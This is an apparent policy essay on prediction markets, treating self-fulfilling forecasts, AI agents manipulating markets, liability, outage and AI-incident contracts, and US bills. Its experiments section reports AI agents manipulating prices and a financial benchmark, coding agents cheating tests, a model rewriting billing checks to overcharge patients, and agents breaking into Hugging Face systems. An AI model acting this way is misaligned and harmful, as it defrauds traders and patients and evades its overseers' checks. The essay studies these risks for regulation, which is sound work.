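Researchers noticed that a version of this problem arises even in systems that only answer questions, because people respond to predictions. A forecast of high inflation changes what consumers buy and so changes inflation, and a forecast of crime changes where the police go, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. It weakens the case for Oracle AI, the idea that a very capable AI would be safer if it made predictions and never acted, which Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues discussed in 2012.

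The usual way of measuring a model's error assumes that the world stays the same whatever the model predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, instead describes performative risk, which in symbols is

PR(*θ*) = E[loss(*z*, *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's settings, and *D*(*θ*) for the data the world produces once people use the model. The model can lower this error by matching the world better or by changing the world to match its predictions. The survey also notes that a firm with enough such influence can steer people toward outcomes that earn it more profit.

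Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes the chance that a shaky bank will fail this month. If it announces 50%, some depositors leave and the true chance is 50%. If it announces 95%, depositors panic and the true chance is 95%. Either forecast is correct once people have heard it. But if the forecaster is scored by squared error, where lower is better, its expected score is 0.25 for the first and about 0.05 for the second. It therefore does better by announcing 95%, even though that makes the bank more likely to fail and the score doesn't reward failure itself. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes the general danger that a predictor could lower its error by choosing among self-fulfilling answers.

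A prediction of an attack usually makes the attack less likely, because officials who believe it add guards. Forecasters that only publish numbers are therefore most dangerous when they predict panics, such as bank runs, which a prediction can help cause.

Whether a system learns to exploit its influence depends on how its developers train it. Training on events that have already happened gives it no practice at influencing results, because its answers cannot affect them. Training on live events over many rounds could unintentionally reward influence. Researchers have called such rewards hidden incentives, because a system may not respond to them until a change in the training method leads it to. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes large-scale training on event outcomes and says that self-fulfilling forecasts need further research.

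*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making predictors compete in a zero-sum contest, so that a predictor that merely made the world easier to predict would help its rival as much as itself. Prediction markets are also zero-sum apart from fees, but they don't give the same protection. A trader who secretly causes an outage can take the other side's money, because only those who know the plan can predict the event.

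People adapt to predictions, even arbitrary ones. In an experiment with 201 people, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) had participants repeatedly choose between taking one box and taking two while an AI predicted their choice. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because participants increasingly took two. The AI was not trying to influence anyone, so the study does not show that an AI would try to cause this effect.

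### What have experiments found?

In simulations, trading agents have learned to manipulate markets on their own. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) replayed recorded Nasdaq orders through a simulated exchange. One agent learned by trial and error to maximize the change in the value of its holdings, with no other instruction. Besides trading, it could choose the mood of social media posts written by a language model. A second trading program bought or sold according to the posts' tone.

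The agent learned to choose moods for its posts that pushed the other program into trades that helped it. Its average daily profit was about $800, compared with about $530 for an agent that couldn't post. The exact gain is uncertain, since profits varied by thousands of dollars between runs and rose for only seven of the nine securities. The other program also had no way to learn that the posts were unreliable, as human traders might.

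*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports an earlier experiment that comes closer to settlement tampering. In 2023, Shearer and colleagues trained an agent to make a profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published reference value that can determine what other contracts pay.

Groups of agents can also manipulate prices without any agreement. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations in which learning programs that could plan ahead, without communicating, pushed a price above the asset's true value and then sold to traders who had followed the rise. Goldstein considers such results credible guides to real markets because the programs can't distinguish a simulation from a real market. That removes one source of error, but the other traders in the simulation may still behave differently from real ones.

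The language models that run most of today's agents may be harder to push into new strategies. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained them by reinforcement learning, in which actions that earn more become more frequent, and had them trade an asset or set prices against rivals. The models learned which actions their rivals' behavior made profitable, but only among the actions they readily tried. An agent that never attempts sabotage can't learn from its trading profits that sabotage makes money. But some models do attempt sabotage, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident.

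Unclear instructions also affect whether agents cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a written specification and a set of tests that contradicted it. The agents were supposed to follow the specification, but their work would be accepted only if it passed the tests. Five models cheated to pass in 88% of runs. When the researchers added one sentence stating which took priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, so the true rate is probably below about 1%. Two Claude models had followed the specification without the extra sentence. An instruction such as "make money only by forecasting, and do nothing to affect the events" might therefore prevent most manipulation that nobody asked the agent to do, if the person who sets it up thinks to include the instruction.

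An agent that refuses a direct order to do harm may still do it under vaguer pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents in simulated jobs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused when told to reach a billing target that required overcharging for patients' care. When it had financial incentives but no such order, it rewrote the programs that assigned and checked the billing codes so that more claims would earn higher payments. One explanation in the paper is that an explicit order makes the conflict obvious, so the agent recognizes it and refuses. Telling an agent to "win as much as you can" in a market is closer to those incentives than to an order to "take down this website".

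No published experiment appears to have tested whether agents with real stakes will manipulate events without being told to. Byrd's agent manipulated prices in a simulation, and the coding and billing agents had nothing to trade. The agents in *Prediction Arena* traded real money, but their tools were for researching and trading, not for acting on events. Researchers could test for unprompted manipulation without causing harm by offering an agent a small real bet on whether a web page would change by Friday, giving it the password to edit the page, and seeing what it did. Until someone runs a test like that, the danger is plausible, but its frequency is unknown.

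### Who answers for an unprompted act?

Suppose the agent with $1,000 floods the website, the contracts pay, and the agent's owner learns only afterward how it made the money. The CFTC's main rule against manipulation, Rule 180.1, bars fraud and fraud-based manipulation that a person commits "intentionally or recklessly". The CFTC adopted the rule in *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) and modeled it on a securities rule that the Supreme Court had interpreted as excluding mere carelessness.

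The CFTC first applied the rule against manipulation to a prediction market in July 2026. Former Congressman George Santos had traded contracts on whether he would attend that year's State of the Union address. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) describes how he bought Yes contracts, asked on social media what suit he should wear, and sold after the price rose. He later built a No position and, on the day of the speech, posted that he was watching from an airport. He settled by giving up about $17,500 in profit, paying an equal penalty and accepting a three-year trading ban, so no court tested the agency's reasoning.

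Akin Gump points out that insider-trading law didn't fit Santos's case, because he traded on his own plans and could not steal information from himself. The same is true of someone who bets on an outage and then causes it, so the CFTC would have to bring a manipulation case, which requires a guilty state of mind. If the owner directed the agent to cause the outage, the owner's intent meets that requirement. If nobody directed it, LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an article by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, finds it unclear who, if anyone, had the required state of mind. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded exchanges and firms that existing duties apply when they use AI, but did not address this question.

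Brokers have tried to settle responsibility for agents' actions by contract. Robinhood lets customers connect AI agents to a separate trading account. It told Adoni (2026, *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*) that customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and what they do. Such terms can decide who bears a loss, but they can't establish what a customer intended. Robinhood's warnings might still help a prosecutor. It tells customers that agents can behave unexpectedly and may be hard to stop in real time, so a customer who then gave an agent hacking tools and a betting account would struggle to claim they didn't know the risk.

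Cline calls this mismatch the "intent gap" and explains why the usual ways around it fail:

- Willful blindness requires someone to believe that wrongdoing is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it, which an engineer who never imagined the strategy has not done.
- Employers answer for their employees, but an agent is not an employee.
- A person who controls a violator can be liable for knowingly inducing the violation, which brings back the question of intent.

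The last argument is weaker than it looks, because the statute Cline quotes also covers a controlling person who "did not act in good faith", and deploying an agent with no limits or monitoring might not count as good faith. But a person must still have committed a violation, and an AI agent is not a person under current law.

Cline proposes looking for guilt earlier, in the design of the agent's goal, its training and the decision to release it without safeguards. Firms that documented these steps would start with a presumption in their favor. The proposal reaches people who could have prevented the harm. But Cline would hold them responsible for foreseeable manipulation, and failing to foresee something is often only carelessness, which Rule 180.1 doesn't cover, so Congress might have to change the law. Recklessness may become easier to prove as incidents and experiments accumulate, because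 a developer who has read about them can no longer claim that nobody expected such behavior.

Criminal law has a similar difficulty. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors and courts to struggle over whether the person behind a misbehaving agent can or should be criminally liable. They would struggle most when that person hopes the agent will misbehave. Such a person could buy outage contracts through an agent with powerful tools, tell it only to maximize profit and never mention an attack. The expected penalty *F* in the formula would then be small. The arrangement resembles Jim Bell's scheme and has the same weakness, since the owner could still be convicted if a message revealed that hope.

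Kalshi's own rule applies regardless of intent. It forbids anyone who has any influence on an event, "no matter the scale", from trading on it, and Akin Gump reports that the exchange has used it to fine and suspend two political candidates who bet on their own races. But anyone with a capable hacking agent might have some influence over a website's uptime. Read literally, the rule would bar a large and growing number of people from trading outage contracts, and Kalshi could hardly tell who they were.

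Refusing to list the contract also requires no proof of anyone's intent. Macey and Enriques, two law professors, recommend this in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (2026) for "corruption-prone" contracts, whose outcomes traders can materially influence. They compare it to the insurable-interest requirement in life insurance, which applies before any murder takes place. Undirected agents strengthen this argument, because the threat of prosecution can't deter an owner who doesn't know what the agent is doing. They may also make more contracts corruption-prone, since an agent may now be able to influence an outcome that no trader could influence last year.

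### Detection, ransoms and danger without markets

The CFTC, a US regulator, is also using AI to look for suspicious trades, according to Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026). But it is hard to find an attacker before the event. If one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a system flags every attacker but also 0.1% of honest traders, about 99% of its alarms will be false.

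Finding the attacker becomes much easier after the event, because the market has a list of everyone who won. Investigators could use AI to check 2,000 winning accounts for shared devices, payments and timing with little effort. Betting on an attack therefore leaves evidence that the attack alone would not. This argument is strong on a registered exchange, where accounts have names, and weaker offshore, where the list may contain only wallets. An investigation after the event also protects victims only if the prospect of being caught deters the attacker beforehand.

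As discussed earlier, professional criminals may ignore small markets because ransom and share trading pay better. Agents weaken this argument, because a human hacker who spends a week on a $5,000 bet gives up a week of ransom work, while someone running many agents can pursue both. The argument hardly applies when an agent manipulates a market without being told to. A model asked to trade profitably would probably recognize a ransom demand as a crime and might refuse to make one, but it may treat a misleading post or a burst of traffic to a website as part of the task.

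Capable agents would be dangerous even without prediction markets. Spies, extortionists and people with grudges can already use agents, and better safeguards on the models would reduce their attacks as well as any that bets might motivate. A ban would prevent only the attacks that would not happen without the markets. If agents carried out 1,000 serious attacks a year and contracts prompted ten of them, a perfect ban would prevent 1% of the attacks. Safeguards deserve more effort than a ban, but that is no reason to keep a contract that has little value of its own.

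Contracts also create new motives for attacks. An agent told to make money has very little reason to attack a clinic that can't pay a ransom and has no shares to bet against. If an exchange lists a contract on whether the clinic's systems will go down, the agent can profit by betting that they will and then attacking them.

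## Should outages and AI incidents be treated like attacks?

When a hospital's computers go down, patients are equally badly off whether a hacker or a faulty update caused the outage. The Special Rule treats the two differently, because it covers terrorism and crime but not accidents. An exchange can often describe the same event either way, so whether the rule applies depends largely on how the exchange words the contract.

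### A cyberattack on New York's electricity

Suppose an exchange lists this contract:

> Yes pays $1 if a cyberattack shuts down New York's power grid for more than 24 hours during 2027, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attributes the attack to a foreign state or a politically motivated group.

In June the CFTC gave a nearly identical contract as an example of one that involves terrorism. The agency interprets terrorism to include attacks that cause serious disruption by non-physical means, if they involve coercion or intimidation and have some connection to a political or social cause. Nobody has to identify the attackers' demands or the group responsible. The final rule keeps the settlement test behind that example, as Gayed explains, and the agency expects to refuse nearly all contracts that settle directly on terrorism, so it would probably reject this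 one if it reviewed it.

The classification is slightly odd, because elsewhere in the June proposal the CFTC limited terrorism to acts outside the United States. It reasoned that any crime inside the country already counts as unlawful activity, whether or not it is also terrorism. Deleting the words about politics wouldn't save the contract either. A gang that blacks out New York for a ransom commits a federal crime, and in June the agency thought contracts on specific federal crimes were highly likely to be contrary to the public interest.

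The money is probably not the main danger. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to about six hours. Keeping New York dark for more than 24 hours would be far harder, and the groups most able to do it are governments, for which the winnings from a prediction market would be trivial. The reasons to refuse the contract are mostly those that apply to any bet on a specific attack, such as leaks and false signals. In June the CFTC added that publicity about a contract on a particular crime might inspire copycats.

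Under the attribution clause, criminals who only wanted money would have to make their attack look political, much as the Dortmund bomber wrote letters in the name of Islamists. If their false evidence led CISA to blame a foreign government, that could do more harm than the power cut. Attribution can also take months, so the officials working on it would know how the contract would settle long before other traders did.

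Banning this contract would do hedgers very little harm. A long blackout spoils a restaurant's food whatever the cause, so the restaurant would rather have a contract that pays for any long blackout.

### Four hours without a cloud service

The same is true of cloud services, which rent out computing power over the internet. When a large one fails, thousands of its customers' websites can fail with it, and those customers would want a contract like this:

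> Yes pays $1 if the named cloud service is unavailable for more than four hours in a row before April 1, 2027.

An exchange could write the same contract for a chatbot. Neither version mentions an attack, and many long outages are accidents, as those of November 2026 seem to have been. But under the neutral-wording principle the CFTC set out in June, a contract involves terrorism, assassination or war if one of them could trigger the payout, unless the terms rule it out. A political group could take down a cloud service for four hours, so the contract would involve terrorism even though a botched update is much more likely to trigger it.

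In its examples, the agency said that a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment facilities are still functioning on a certain date would involve war, because bombing could stop them, but that the contract on oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, described earlier, would not. A cloud service resembles both examples, because it can stop functioning, as the enrichment plants can, and its uptime is a commercial measurement, like a volume of shipping. An exchange might therefore try asking what percentage of March the service was available instead of whether it was down for four hours, though a saboteur could win either bet.

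Taken literally, the principle covers many harmless contracts. In August 2024, the organizers of three Taylor Swift concerts in Vienna canceled them after police uncovered a plot inspired by the Islamic State. Under the principle, a contract on whether a concert will be canceled involves terrorism unless its terms exclude that cause. This breadth is manageable for the CFTC because its finding only allows a review and doesn't require one. When a contract may involve one of the listed subjects, the CFTC expects the exchange to explain in its filing whether it does and, if so, why the contract is not contrary to the public interest. An exchange that wants a definite answer can submit the contract for approval instead of certifying it.

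The principle also leaves out ordinary crime. It names terrorism, assassination and war, but the person most likely to attack a cloud service to win a bet is an ordinary criminal. An exchange that excluded only politically motivated attacks might take the contract outside the Special Rule and still pay a hacker who acted only for money. Extending the principle to every crime would fix this but cover nearly every contract, since arson could decide a contract on a warehouse fire and theft could decide one on a late delivery.

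A better draft would exclude every deliberate attack:

> Yes pays $1 if the named cloud service is unavailable for more than four hours in a row before April 1, 2027, because of a software fault, a hardware failure, the weather or an employee's mistake. If the provider or a government agency reports within 30 days that someone caused the outage deliberately, the contract settles at the last price before the outage began.

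The contract would keep most of its hedging value, since it would still cover accidents, which might be nine in ten long outages. Settling at the last price when an outage is deliberate leaves an attacker little to gain on either side, as in a contract with a death clause.

But someone now has to determine the cause, and the people best placed to do so work for the provider. A company might prefer to blame hackers for its own mistake, or to describe a break-in as a fault. A trader who had bet on No could also interfere. Three hours into an accidental outage, when Yes costs 80 cents, the trader could falsely claim responsibility for an attack and hope that the provider believed it for 30 days. The CFTC raised a similar concern in June, arguing that doctors' diagnoses and injury reports are not objective enough to settle contracts on sports injuries. An engineer's account of why a network failed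 is probably no more objective, and the engineer may have caused the failure.

### Who would buy cover against downtime?

Suppose an online shop loses $5,000 for every hour its cloud service is down. Cyber insurance can cover lost business, but policies often exclude about the first eight hours, so a five-hour outage would cost the shop $25,000 with no insurance payout. The shop could cover that loss by buying 25,000 outage contracts that each pay $1. At 5 cents each, they would cost $1,250.

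Exchanges have begun to sell small hedges of this kind for other risks. *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer ‘Insurance’ Business With Kalshi Cover* (Gouker, 2026) describes an insurance-like product that Kalshi introduced for consumers in November 2026, starting with weather and concerts. A Kalshi marketing email, reprinted in *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge* (Gouker, 2026), described a property manager in Big Sky, Montana, who loses early bookings if the ski resort opens late. He bought No on the resort opening before November 22, so a delay would pay him. An advertisement is weak evidence of how many businesses want such cover, but the loss it describes is real, and it is hard to see who else would insure it.

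The ski contract also has a weakness that outage contracts would share. The resort's managers choose the opening date, so they and anyone they tell can bet knowing the date. Nobody is hurt if a lift opens a week late, but a trader who can decide when a payment network comes back could do serious harm by delaying it.

According to *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* (Gouker, 2026), Kalshi has also been preparing to let users request a market that does not yet exist and invite professional traders to quote a price. Instructions for contracts on single flights appeared on the exchange's website one day in November and were gone later that day. Such requests would help a hedger find a seller, but they would also let an attacker ask for a contract on a chosen target instead of hoping that an exchange had listed one. A passenger who had bet on a delay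 could hold up a flight by phoning in a bomb threat. The request would leave a record, though, and a professional trader might be suspicious of a large order for outage cover on one obscure company.

Insurers already sell some of this risk to investors without creating the same temptation. A catastrophe bond pays interest, but its buyers lose some or all of their money if a stated disaster happens. In January 2023 the insurer Beazley sold a $45 million catastrophe bond covering cyberattacks, and the reinsurer Hannover Re has since sponsored a smaller one covering cloud outages. The investors are in the position of No holders, and only the insurer is in the position of a Yes holder, so a hacker can't buy that side. The insurer receives the money because it owes claims to its customers.

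Small businesses can't issue bonds, but they can buy insurance that works like an event contract, paying a fixed sum when a service has been down for a set time. Only buyers that depend on the service, such as online shops, can get this cover. Outage contracts would be useful mainly where no insurer offers it at a sensible price, or where an insurer wants to pass on the risk.

### The people who can prolong an outage

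Engineers as well as hackers could decide the outcome of an outage contract. In September 2026 the CFTC told exchanges to address the heightened risk of manipulation before listing contracts on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. An outage is less obviously under one person's control, but once it has begun, a few engineers may decide how long it lasts.

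Suppose an engineer has bought 5,000 Yes contracts on the four-hour outage for $500. The service fails by accident, and after three hours and 50 minutes the engineer is ready to restore it. By waiting ten more minutes for "testing", the engineer can make the contracts worth $5,000 instead of nothing. Waiting takes almost no money or effort, and it would be very hard to prove that the extra test was unnecessary. If punishment would cost the engineer the equivalent of $2 million, as in the earlier example, waiting is profitable on average as long as the chance of punishment is below 1 in 400.

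An engineer who held No would instead be tempted to declare the service restored after three hours and 55 minutes, while many customers still couldn't connect. If the exchange settled the contract from the company's own status page, that might be enough to win.

The exchange can reduce both temptations by ending the all-or-nothing payout at four hours. If the payout rose steadily from nothing to $1 over eight hours, ten extra minutes would add only about $104 to the value of 5,000 contracts. The exchange could also rely on independent monitors that test the service from many places, instead of on the company's page.

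Exchanges could also bar insiders from trading, and the CFTC said in June that such bars would count in a contract's favor. But an exchange doesn't know who works for a cloud provider or for its contractors and suppliers. Under the rule on identity data that Tupikova describes, an investigator could compare the winners with the provider's staff list after the event, but an engineer could still ask a friend to place the bet.

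### Does any listed subject cover an AI incident?

A contract on harm by AI is easy to write badly. Suppose it pays if an AI system causes a death or at least $10 million in damage before July 1, 2027. Armies use AI to help find and strike targets, so this contract could pay because of a death in a war, and the neutral-wording principle would make it a war contract. It could also pay because a criminal used AI to empty a bank. A narrower version leaves both out:

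> Yes pays $1 if, before July 1, 2027, the developer of the named AI model publicly confirms that the model caused a death or at least $10 million in damage when nobody had instructed it to cause harm.

No subject on the list clearly covers this contract. The nearest is unlawful activity, but most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, it was unclear whether anybody had one, though the same break-in by a person would probably have been a crime. The CFTC takes a fairly wide view of what is unlawful, and in June it counted judge-made rules as well as statutes. A developer whose carelessness leads to a death may well have broken a judge-made rule. But a court might need years to decide that, and the agency has ten days after the contract is listed to open a review.

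Congress let the CFTC fill such gaps, because the Special Rule also covers "other similar activity" that the agency identifies by rule or regulation. In June the CFTC said it would first adopt a rule declaring that an activity resembles a listed one in a way that matters to the public interest. It would then review individual contracts on that activity like any others, so adding an activity would not automatically ban contracts on it. The final rule still covers similar activities that the agency adds later, according to EconoTimes.

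There is a strong case that outages and AI incidents resemble attacks in the incentives that betting on them creates. The CFTC objected to contracts on specific crimes because they could reward the crime and because individuals or small groups could decide the outcome. Both objections apply to AI incidents, which are probably the easiest harmful events for an agent to cause. An incident that led to a death or $10 million in damage would be harder to cause.

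The legal case is weaker, because everything on the list is something people do, such as fighting wars or playing games, while an incident is something that goes wrong. The agency could address this by defining the activity as conduct by an AI system that would be a crime if a person did it on purpose. That definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Judges no longer have to defer to the agency, so one might still find that such conduct isn't similar enough to the activities on the list.

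At the pace of the CFTC's latest rule, the change would also take about eight months from proposal to taking effect. By then, models might be able to cause incidents that its drafters had not imagined. The duty to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate already applies, whether or not anybody committed a crime.

### Who decides that an incident happened?

An exchange could settle an AI-incident contract using a public database, the company's own statement, or a regulator's or court's finding, but none of these works well.

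Incident databases depend largely on news reports, and their editors must decide what counts. Only about half the entries in the list of AI-assisted attacks described earlier are rated as confirmed uses of AI. If a contract paid out when the next entry appeared, a trader could submit a dubious report or pressure an editor, as traders reportedly pressured the journalist who covered the war with Iran. Settling only on confirmed entries would help, but a few volunteers or researchers would then decide who gets paid.

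Companies know more, but they may disagree with their critics about how serious an incident was, as Anthropic did with Cathedral in October. A contract on a "serious security breach" at Anthropic would have ended in a dispute. The $10 million threshold has the same problem, because the damage estimate would probably come from the developer.

A court's finding would be the most reliable of the three, but it could arrive years after the contract was due to settle.

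### Would these contracts reward secrecy?

If the contract pays Yes holders only when an incident is publicly confirmed, traders holding No win whenever an incident stays secret until the deadline. Suppose a manager at the developer holds 20,000 No contracts, bought at 90 cents each for $18,000. On June 20 the manager learns that the model has caused $12 million in damage. The contracts are worthless if the company announces this before July 1, but pay $20,000 if it waits until July 2. One more round of internal checks would be enough to delay the announcement, without anyone lying or destroying evidence.

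The same contract also rewards exposing the incident, and for someone with no existing position that reward is much larger than the reward for keeping quiet. An employee who learns of the incident on June 20 could spend $1,000 on 10,000 Yes contracts at 10 cents and leak the news, for a profit of $9,000. Spending the same $1,000 on No contracts and keeping quiet would earn about $111, so leaking would be about 81 times as profitable.

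That is some comfort, but less than you would expect from the ratio, because keeping quiet is easy and usually safe, while leaking can end a career. People who own No would also lose their whole stake by leaking, and a company's staff are among the people most likely to have bet that its model is safe. Someone who stands to gain from a leak has a reason to exaggerate it or make it up, so colleagues and reporters would have good reason to distrust warnings from anyone who might own Yes. To bring incidents to light, a government could instead pay whistleblowers directly, after checking their claims.

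Companies have much stronger reasons than any bet to hide incidents, such as lost customers and lawsuits, so a contract would add little to the motives of the firm as a whole. It matters more for the individual engineer or manager who decides whether to report a problem upward, and safety work depends on these people admitting mistakes and near misses early. In its June discussion of sport, the CFTC was ready to refuse contracts on fights between players, even if hardly anyone would start a fight to win a bet, because such a market would harm the culture of the game. The same argument seems at least as good for a laboratory's culture of reporting its own failures.

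### What would a public forecast of AI risk be worth?

On the other hand, the information these markets produce is valuable. An insurer that sells cover for AI failures needs an estimate of how often they will happen, and so does a hospital choosing between two suppliers. Outsiders can estimate this from public evidence, as they can with wars.

A service's past outages may be nearly enough to estimate the risk of another without a market. If a service has had three outages of more than four hours in the past five years, the average is 0.15 a quarter, and the chance of at least one in the next quarter is about 14%. Anyone with the company's outage history can calculate this, though traders might improve on the estimate if they knew of a risky upgrade.

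Market prices can also misstate the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening within a year. A trader who buys No at 99 cents can earn at most a cent over the year, while a savings account might pay 4%. To match the savings account on average, the trader can't pay more than about 95 cents for No, so Yes may trade near 5 cents, five times the true risk. Exchanges can reduce this distortion by paying interest on the money they hold. For the very worst outcomes, the price would be too low. Nobody would be around to collect on a bet on human extinction, so Yes is worth nothing to a buyer however likely extinction is.

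Thin trading also pushes the combined price of Yes and No above the $1 payout, which makes a market's estimate imprecise and its hedges expensive. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a set of contracts on how much the company will be worth when it goes public, has drawn $319,365 in trading, about one eight-hundredth of the February total for a US strike on Iran. For the range from $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion, Yes cost 21 cents and No cost 85, for a total of $1.06.

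Contracts like these also show how hard it is to separate bets on AI incidents from other bets on AI. When Yes on a valuation below $1.25 trillion cost 2.4 cents, anyone who could cause or leak a damaging failure just before the company went public could have profited from it cheaply. Trading in that range came to only $12,323, so the profit would have been small. The terms don't mention an incident, so a rule about AI incidents would not cover these contracts.

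Contracts on totals would give the safest forecasts. One might pay if insurers' worldwide payouts for AI failures in 2027 exceed $1 billion. Insurers and regulators could use the forecast, and a person who caused a $10 million incident would move the total by only 1% of the threshold. The contract would settle slowly because claims take time, and it wouldn't help the hospital choose a supplier.

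## How well would a ban work, and what are the alternatives?

If the United States banned harmful-event contracts, some of the trading would move to offshore platforms. In its June proposal, the CFTC counted this as a reason against refusing a contract. It reasoned that where demand is strong, keeping a contract off registered exchanges would probably not end the trading and might push it into less supervised markets. This argument is odd when applied to killings, because it grows stronger as more people want to bet on them. The agency does not seem to give it much weight there, since it expects to refuse nearly all contracts that settle directly on assassination, terrorism or war.

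### Does the trade move offshore?

Past bans have had mixed results. In 2006 Congress made it illegal for gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets. PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, left the American market, but rivals such as PokerStars stayed and took over many of its customers. The trade shrank sharply only in 2011, when prosecutors charged the rivals' founders and seized the companies' web addresses.

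Intrade, an Irish prediction market popular with Americans, closed its American customers' accounts after the CFTC sued it in November 2012, and shut down the following March. It blamed financial irregularities, so the loss of those customers was probably not the only cause. Polymarket, by contrast, grew offshore after it paid the CFTC a $1.4 million penalty in January 2022 and agreed to stop offering unregistered contracts to Americans. Its contracts on the winner of the 2024 presidential election drew more than $3 billion in trading.

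Offshore platforms serve demand that registered exchanges refuse, such as the $252.7 million traded on a US strike on Iran in February 2026. But nobody knows how much of that money came from Americans, or how much would have gone to Kalshi if it had listed the same contract. The best evidence would come from comparing trading before and after the CFTC ordered an exchange to drop a war contract, though the CFTC has never given such an order.

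A legal contract that excludes death can also attract a lot of money. Before Kalshi paused its contract on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader, traders had put $54 million into it, according to *Sen. Schiff Introduces Bill Banning Event Contracts Tied to War, Death* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Some of those traders evidently did not know that the contract excluded death.

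### What a ban shrinks

Causing an event is profitable when the trading gain, *q*(*r* − *p*), exceeds the cost of acting, *c*, plus the expected penalty, *F*. A ban mainly reduces *q*, the number of contracts an attacker can buy, because it drives away the people who would take the other side of the trade. Most people who pay 90 cents for a No contract want a small, safe profit of 10 cents. Few of them would set up a crypto wallet, break the law and trust an unaccountable platform with their money to get it. Those who stayed would probably be warier of large Yes orders and charge more to fill them.

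The cheap attack by an AI agent described earlier costs $10,000, carries an expected penalty of $5,000 and has a 90% chance of success. At 10 cents a contract, the attacker must buy 18,750 contracts to break even. If registered exchanges had 100,000 on sale, the attacker could expect a profit of $65,000. If a ban left only 15,000 on sale offshore, the attacker could expect to lose $3,000, but if it left 40,000, the attacker could still expect to make $17,000.

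Attackers are also harder to catch when trading moves offshore. Suppose the expected penalty is $20,000 on a registered exchange that records its customers' names, and $5,000 offshore. The attacker then needs 37,500 contracts to break even on the registered exchange but only 18,750 offshore. If the offshore market were half as large as the one it replaced, the same attacks would still be profitable, but would earn about half as much. A ban therefore makes people safer only if it reduces trading by more than it reduces the attacker's risk.

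A ban would also have a benefit even if nobody tried to cause the events being bet on. Rory Smead, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues that betting can make people invested in an outcome they would otherwise think bad. Registered exchanges reach customers through ordinary investing apps, so they could spread that attitude to far more people than a site that Americans can use only by evading restrictions.

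### The bills in Congress

On November 19, 2026, the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act by voice vote. It was the first bill on prediction markets to clear either chamber, according to Grigera Naón's *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (2026). The bill would replace the CFTC's judgment with a ban by subject, which sets *q* to zero on registered exchanges from the start. Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026), an article on a site that tracks Congress, describes the two groups of contracts that exchanges could no longer list:

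- contracts that expressly reference terrorism, assassination, war or operations by the US armed forces
- contracts that, when listed, are reasonably expected to settle mainly on a person's death.

The second group fills a gap in the Special Rule, which lists assassination but not death from other causes. Representative Mike Levin introduced the House version and, in his office's *Rep. Levin & Sen. Schiff Introduce New Bicameral Legislation* (2026), complained of "gaping holes that allow traders to profit off death."

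The Senate narrowed the bill before passing it. The text that Schiff introduced in March, the U.S. Senate's *DEATH BETS Act* (2026), covered any event contract that "involves, relates to, or references" the listed subjects, or that correlates closely with someone's death. Under that wording, the CFTC could probably have treated "Maduro Out by January 31, 2026?" as a contract related to war. The version that passed would probably allow it, because the contract's title mentions no military operation and few people would have expected Maduro's death to settle it. Yet Schiff cited betting on Maduro's removal in his speech for the bill. Death was one of the most likely ways for Khamenei, who was 86, to leave office, so the passed version might well ban a contract on his departure unless its terms excluded death, as Kalshi's did.

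The bill's most important clause for AI would let the CFTC add similar activities by rule. Under the Special Rule, adding an activity only opens contracts on it to review, but under the bill it would ban them. The CFTC could then ban all bets on attacks by AI agents without new legislation, if the courts agreed that such attacks were similar to terrorism or war.

The bill applies only to registered exchanges and clearinghouses, so it would not reach offshore platforms, where most of the war contracts trade. The House must also pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, or its supporters will have to start again in the next one. Their chances may improve then, because Democrats, who have criticized the industry most, won both chambers in November.

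The U.S. Senate's *BETS OFF Act*, which Chris Murphy introduced, would also apply to bettors. It would ban placing, accepting or facilitating bets on terrorism, assassination or war, except for insurance whose buyer has an insurable interest. Greg Casar introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *BETS OFF Act* (2026). Neither bill had passed its chamber when the Senate approved Schiff's bill.

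Murphy's bill also covers some events that are not mainly financial, commercial or economic, including government actions, events that somebody completely controls, and events whose outcome somebody knows in advance. This would catch a bet on a secret raid, but it is poorly suited to harm caused by AI agents. An outage at a cloud service is arguably a commercial event, so it may be exempt. An AI incident may not be commercial, but an attacker who can cause one does not completely control the outcome, since another incident might happen by accident. And when an exchange lists a contract, it cannot know whether somebody already knows the outcome.

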